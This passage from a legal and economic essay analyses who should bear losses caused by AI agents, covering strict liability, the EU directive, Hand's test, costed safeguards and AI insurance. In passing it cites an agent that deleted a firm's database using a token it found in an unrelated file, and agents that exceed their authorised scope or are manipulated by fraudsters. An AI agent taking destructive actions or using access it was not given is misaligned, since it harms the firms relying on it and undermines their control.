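Some members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability traditionally applies to dangerous activities or to products with a limited purpose. A general-purpose agent could cause many kinds of harm to many people, and companies might avoid markets where they faced unlimited claims. Others saw some merit in the comparison with dangerous activities and cited *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 British case in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The case established that people who bring something dangerous onto their land can be liable if it escapes, even if they were careful.

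A rule for dangerous things, such as reservoirs, would fit most everyday agents badly, including one that tidies photos. But the EU directive shows that strict liability need not be open-ended. It sets no maximum amount, yet it excludes most of the losses that could spread widely, including financial losses and leaked data. As a result, it also excludes many victims with good claims.

Another objection is that users will become careless if someone else pays. Reducing compensation when the victim was partly at fault answers part of this. Users also have reasons to be careful even if they will be compensated, since money can't fully replace lost photos and claiming takes time. However, neither point applies when the agent harms a stranger, because the user doesn't suffer the loss. A rule that protected users completely from strangers' claims would be harder to defend than one that let the developer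 recover a share of the compensation from a reckless user.

The group also worried that strict liability would treat developers who invest in testing and safeguards the same as those who do not. Some members replied that even a careful developer chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable, so it should still pay. The objection is also weaker in practice because a developer whose agents cause fewer accidents has fewer claims to pay. It is stronger for accidents that no safeguard could have prevented. In those cases, the argument for making the developer pay is that it earns money from the agent and can spread the cost over its customers, not that it did anything wrong.

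### Open-source agents and missing defendants

Strict liability may leave a victim with nobody to sue, because the EU directive does not apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers exempted this software to avoid discouraging research and innovation. OpenClaw's volunteers would probably be exempt, and so would someone who publishes a free tool as a hobby. But the directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving its security or compatibility. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services may also be acting commercially.

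The European Parliament and Council explain that a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. If a business sold a ready-made assistant based on OpenClaw, a consumer could sue the business even though the volunteers remained exempt. This puts the loss on a company that earned money from the software and could have changed its defaults before selling it.

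Someone who installs OpenClaw personally has fewer options. The user may have connected it to a commercial model, which is a product with a solvent maker, but would have to show that the model was defective. The model's developer would blame OpenClaw for running commands without approval, and would have a good argument because it did not control that default. If the court agreed, the loss would stay with the user. That may be fair for an expert who chose an experimental program and understood the warnings, but it does not help a stranger whom the agent harmed.

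A commercial developer can also be bankrupt or hard to sue. When the maker is outside the EU, a victim can sue its importer or authorised representative, and sometimes a distributor or online marketplace that fails to identify a responsible company in the EU. These rules work better for imported physical goods than for an agent that a consumer downloads from a foreign website, because there may be no European company involved.

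The directive lets countries set up compensation funds for victims who have no one to sue, preferably without taxpayers' money. Slovakia chose not to create one, according to Wolf Theiss. A fund paid for by commercial agent developers could compensate people harmed by open-source agents, but those developers would object to paying for harm caused by software they did not make. Compulsory insurance would be hard to impose on volunteers, and on users whose insurers are starting to exclude AI from their policies.

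## What each liability rule would lead the parties to do

A party that expects to bear a loss has a reason to spend money preventing it, so liability rules affect how many losses occur as well as who pays for them. Economists who study accidents judge the rules mainly by this effect and prefer the one that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

### Hand, Calabresi and Shavell

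In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide whether it was careless for a barge's attendant to be ashore when a tug set the barge adrift and it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. It is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. A $100 precaution against a one-in-fifty chance of losing $10,000 is worth taking, because the expected loss is $200.

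Hand applied the test to the barge's owner, which was seeking compensation and recovered less because of its own carelessness. The test therefore applies to both sides, and can show whether a developer should have added an automated action check and whether a user should have read a prompt.

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, developed the idea of the least-cost avoider in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. If the law puts a loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, that party can decide whether prevention is worth the money. A court then only has to identify who is best placed to choose the precaution, not work out the right precaution itself. Identifying that party is harder when several parties can each prevent part of a loss, as in the PocketOS deletion.

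Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, analysed accidents that both sides can help prevent. Under negligence, the developer takes reasonable care to avoid liability, and the user takes care because they expect to bear any remaining loss. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory fault, the developer takes care because it expects to pay, and the user takes care to keep the right to compensation. If courts set the standards of care correctly, both rules lead to the same precautions.

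Liability rules differ in how much they encourage each side to engage in the risky activity at all. *Sharing Residual Liability* gives the example of driving. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000, and courts seldom ask whether a journey was worth making. Only the party that bears the remaining loss has a financial reason to cut back. Shavell found that no liability rule gets both sides to choose the right level of activity, so the better rule depends on whose activity matters more. His model assumes that parties care only about average losses and that going to court costs nothing, but neither assumption holds for a small firm with a $2,400 claim.

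### Precautions for 10,000 actions

Suppose a firm's agent proposes 10,000 actions, and the firm itself bears any loss. Most of the figures below are invented, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't indicate the size of real losses.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions among the 10,000 | 10 | Invented |
| Loss from each dangerous action | $20,000 | Invented |
| Time to review one action | 15 seconds | Invented |
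| Value of the reviewer's time | $60 an hour | Invented |
| Dangerous actions a person refuses | 13.6% | Anthropic's experiment |
| Dangerous actions the automated check blocks | 89.0% | Anthropic's experiment |
| Dangerous actions that one or the other stops | 89.6% | Anthropic's experiment |
| Cost of the automated check | $500 | Invented |
| Cost of backups | $300 | Invented |
| Share of the loss that backups save | 40% | Invented |
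| Cost of narrower credentials | $120 | Invented |
| Share of the loss that narrower credentials prevent | 30% | Invented |

Without safeguards, the firm loses $200,000. Reviewing every action takes almost 42 hours and costs $2,500. If review is the only safeguard, it prevents about $27,200 of loss, so Hand's test requires it. The automated check alone prevents about $178,000 of loss and leaves about $22,000. Adding human review to the check prevents about $1,140 more, less than half of what the review costs.

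Whether it is careless to skip the prompts therefore depends on what the developer has supplied. A user whose agent has a good automated check can reasonably skip most of them, but a user without any automated check should read them, even though people do it badly.

This result depends on the invented numbers. Full review on top of the check would pay for itself if each dangerous action cost more than about $43,900, if reading a prompt took less than seven seconds, or if people caught 11% of what the check missed (the testers caught only 5%). If only one action in 100,000 were dangerous, reviewing everything would not be worthwhile even without a check, because it would prevent just $272 of loss. Both catch rates may be lower for actions that look less dangerous than the experiment's commands.

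Reviewing only high-stakes actions is a much better use of time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 of the actions are high-stakes and that these include all ten dangerous ones. Reviewing them costs $125 and prevents $1,140 of loss, even if people do no better than Anthropic's testers. Spending a full minute on each action would raise the cost to $500, still less than the loss prevented. But someone has to pick the right 500. If half the dangerous actions are outside the group, review prevents only $570 of loss, slightly more than the longer review costs.

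Backups and narrower credentials do even better. With the check running, backups save about $8,800 for $300, and narrower credentials save about $6,600 for $120. These savings overlap because a narrower credential may block a deletion that a backup would have reversed. If each measure reduces whatever loss the other leaves, the firm still loses about $9,250 after using both. Reviewing every action would then prevent only another $480 in losses.

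*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the Gordon–Loeb model, originally developed for computer security, to controls on agents' actions. Under certain assumptions, the model implies that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on protection. With an expected loss of $22,000, the limit is about $8,100, but spending $2,500 on reviewing every action would still waste money.

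### Five rules compared

The check, backups and narrower credentials together cost $920 and leave an expected loss of about $9,250. The table shows who would bear that loss under each of five rules and what each rule would encourage the parties to do. It assumes that courts apply Hand's test correctly and that strict liability, unlike liability under the EU's directive, covers business losses and does not require proof of a defect.

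| Rule | Who bears the $9,250 | Precautions the parties have reason to take | If nobody can prove fault | If a party can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclaimer | User | User: backups and narrower credentials, plus review if there is no check. Developer: whatever helps sales | No change | User may go out of business |
| Negligence | User | Developer: the check. User: backups and narrower credentials | Same result as a full disclaimer | A careless developer's victims go unpaid |
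| Negligence with contributory fault | User | Same as negligence, but the user stays careful even when the developer doesn't | User bears the loss if the developer's fault is unproved | A careless developer's victims go unpaid |
| Strict liability with contributory fault | Developer | Developer: the check and any worthwhile improvement. User: backups and narrower credentials | User recovers everything and has less reason to be careful | Loss returns to the user |
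| First payer with contribution | Developer, then partly the tool provider | Same as strict liability, plus safeguards in the tool | Developer bears it all | Developer covers a bankrupt tool provider's share; user bears the loss if the developer is bankrupt |

Under a full disclaimer, the developer could save $500 by leaving out the check. A user with backups and narrower credentials would then lose about $84,000, and could reduce that by about $11,400 only by reviewing every action. Customers who understood this would pay for the check. In Shavell's model, sellers take proper care even without liability if customers know how risky each product is. Anthropic made its check the default while its terms still disclaimed most losses, so commercial pressure, or concern for its users, can sometimes be enough. Commercial pressure is weaker for improvements customers can't see, such as a lower miss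 rate.

A negligence rule can encourage cheap precautions even if claims rarely succeed. If the developer expected to pay only one time in a hundred when it omitted the check, it would still face about $840 in expected liability, so it would spend the $500 on the check. Suppose a better check cost another $4,000 and halved the remaining loss (both figures are invented). It would reduce the loss by about $4,600, so it would be worth building. But a developer that already meets the accepted standard has no reason to build it under negligence, because it doesn't bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would build the better check without waiting for a court to decide that reasonable care required it.

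Contributory fault could do harm if courts applied it to the wrong precaution. If a court blamed users for every unread prompt, careful users would spend $2,500 to prevent $1,140 of loss. Under Hand's test, it makes more sense to blame users for having no backup. Suppose a user skips both backups and narrower credentials, and a court cuts their compensation by 40%, an illustrative figure. The user loses about $8,800, so users would have good reason to spend $420 on these precautions beforehand. Maryland's all-or-nothing rule goes much further and would push people towards wasteful precautions.

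The first four rules often give a tool provider little reason to act, especially if its own contract caps its liability. Suppose it could delay deletions at a hypothetical cost of $200 and prevent $1,000 of the remaining loss. If a court would treat the lack of a delay as fault and make the provider contribute 20% of the $9,250, or $1,850, the provider would add the delay to avoid that contribution. If it had to contribute 20% either way, the delay would reduce its contribution by only $200, the same amount the delay costs.

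Strict liability and first-payer rules also work only if the developer can pay. A company with $1 million can't lose more than that, so it has little more financial reason to prevent a $50 million accident than a $1 million one. Either rule would therefore need compulsory insurance or minimum asset requirements, at least for agents that could cause large losses.

### How much people use agents

The $9,250 expected loss that remains after everyone has taken care comes to about 93 cents per action. If delegating an action saves the firm only 50 cents of labour, the firm should do the work itself. Under a disclaimer or negligence, the firm bears the loss, so it has a reason to do the work itself, provided it knows the risk. Under strict liability, the developer bears the loss, and a firm paying a flat subscription would delegate anyway. A developer that charged for each action could include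 the expected loss in the price. Pricing each action by its risk would be harder, although a developer can often tell a file search from a payment.

Users decide how much to delegate to an agent, which is a valid argument for leaving them with some of their own losses. The argument doesn't apply to outsiders, who can't reduce how much the agent is used. If the agent harms an outsider and both the developer and user have been careful, a negligence rule leaves the outsider with the loss, while the two parties who control how much the agent does pay nothing. Strict liability makes much more sense in these cases.

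American courts, however, generally reserve this kind of strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018) argues that the requirement that an activity be uncommon is a serious mistake, because it exempts every common danger. It would exempt agents too as they become common. Removing it would matter mainly for agents that control something highly dangerous, such as industrial equipment.

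### Care that nobody can observe

These rules work only if someone can tell afterwards whether a party took care, which is difficult when that party is a user reviewing an agent's actions. A log can record that the bookkeeper clicked "allow" after four seconds, but not whether the bookkeeper understood the payment. If a court can't tell whether a user was attentive, it can't reliably reduce compensation for inattention, and a user who expects compensation has less reason to be attentive.

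The objection is correct, but in the example a user with a good automated check who stops reading prompts adds only $1,140 to the loss. The user's more valuable precautions also leave evidence, since the parties can check whether a backup exists, and the company that issued a credential knows what the credential permitted.

The user's attention matters more when only the user knows that an action, such as deleting a colleague's files, is wrong. Even then, the user can take the precaution of writing a sentence that states the agent's limits, which would remain in the log. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one such sentence greatly reduced the checks' mistakes.

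*Delegation Rights* formally models a user, an agent provider and a platform, such as a shopping site on which the agent acts. Each invests in making the agent useful or safe, and the user's investment includes monitoring. The parties can't specify these investments in a contract. If the platform can block agents at will, the user and agent provider invest too little, because the platform could later shut them out or demand a larger share of the gains. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, the agent provider spends too little on safety, because other people bear part of the harm.

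The paper proposes requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable conditions, such as keeping an audit trail and letting users withdraw permission. In its simulations, this rule produces better results than giving either side full control, but the simulations use assumed values, not estimates from any real dispute. The proposal is useful because an auditor can check the conditions. It fits the provider's duties better than the user's, since a certificate can confirm that an agent keeps logs but not that anyone reads them.

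In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) is more doubtful about supervision. Employers can usually motivate, monitor and penalise their workers. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal ways to make agents' activity visible and assign liability. If he is right, making users liable for poor monitoring would move losses onto them without improving monitoring much.

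### Insurance for the remaining loss

The example firm's loss of $9,250 per 10,000 actions is an average. It may lose nothing in one batch and $20,000 in the next, and a small firm might pay to avoid that uncertainty. An insurer that added 40% (an invented figure) to the expected loss for its costs and profit would charge about $12,950 if the firm had backups and narrower credentials, and about $30,850 if it had neither. The difference would give the firm a strong reason to spend $420 on these safeguards, as long as the insurer could check that they were in place.

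Ordinary insurance policies are moving away from covering AI. Verisk's optional exclusions from January 2026 apply to injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. One of them, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition. This exclusion removes cover only for claims such as defamation and breach of privacy. None of the exclusions affects the misdirected payment, which general liability insurance wouldn't cover anyway.

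It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He defended them by arguing that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risk instead. No leading court case had yet settled how to interpret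 the exclusions.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors or professional mistakes. It applies to any use of AI by the customer, and to a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. An accountant who relied on a supplier's AI-written report could therefore lose cover without using an agent.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies rather than excluded AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually pay after a security event such as unauthorised access. If an agent deletes a database using a login the firm gave it, the deletion may not count as a security event. If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as non-cyber. PocketOS's agent had used a token it found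 in an unrelated file, so the firm's insurer could have argued either that this was a security event or that it wasn't.

New insurance policies are designed to fill this gap. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes cover for small businesses, available from January 2027. It applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or being manipulated by an attacker. The policy may pay for money the firm can't recover, the cost of investigating the incident and claims by outsiders. On this description, the bookkeeper's firm would have a good claim, because a fraudster manipulated the agent.

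Coverage is less clear if there was no fraudster and the bookkeeper approved the agent's mistake. Insurance Journal lists manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures as causes of covered transaction losses, and an approved mistake would not obviously be any of these. A firm that never set limits might also struggle to show that its agent had exceeded them. Written limits could therefore help with an insurance claim as well as prevent the loss.

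*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Cowbell considers how a firm monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. This gives users a reason to take precautions that the developer's contract may only recommend. Cowbell sells the policy through specialist brokers on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

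Other policies cover different parts of the loss. Vaughan describes one from Testudo, a company launched in January 2026, that covers each customer for up to $9.25 million in outsiders' claims over AI output. That would help a firm whose agent gave a client harmful advice, but not one whose agent wiped the firm's own database. Harbor, a San Francisco startup that had raised $10 million by October, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Combining monitoring with cover is sensible because Harbor would pay for bad actions it failed to block, unlike an agent developer that disclaims liability.

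Some insurance conditions apply to the agent's supplier instead of its user. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) set out to build insurance, audits and certification for agents (Fortune, 2025). According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, AIUC's standard has 51 requirements, including outside testing and limits on unauthorised tool calls. Certified agents face new technical tests every quarter. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, and says the certificate makes insurance available for agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. This makes the party that can change the agent responsible for testing it. The arrangement also resembles the certification proposed in *Delegation Rights*, although AIUC's standard is voluntary.

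Insurers are also starting to ask more of users. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* describes growing interest in human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, logs and audits of AI output, and call-back procedures against fraud, though these expectations were still informal. The example suggests that a general demand for human review could waste money, but that a call-back would be worthwhile. If the bookkeeper had to phone the printing company on a known number whenever its bank details changed, the call would take a few minutes and would probably expose the fraud. Unlike a click, it would also give the bookkeeper information that the agent didn't have.

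Pricing these policies is still difficult. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li attributes this to limited records of what agents did and to agents' tendency to behave differently from one run to the next. Agent developers have much better data than insurers because they can see blocked actions and failures across many customers. A developer that bore the losses could use that data to set prices and improve its agent, in effect insuring its own customers. But one faulty model update could leave it facing claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers have the same worry, and some are already discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many companies.
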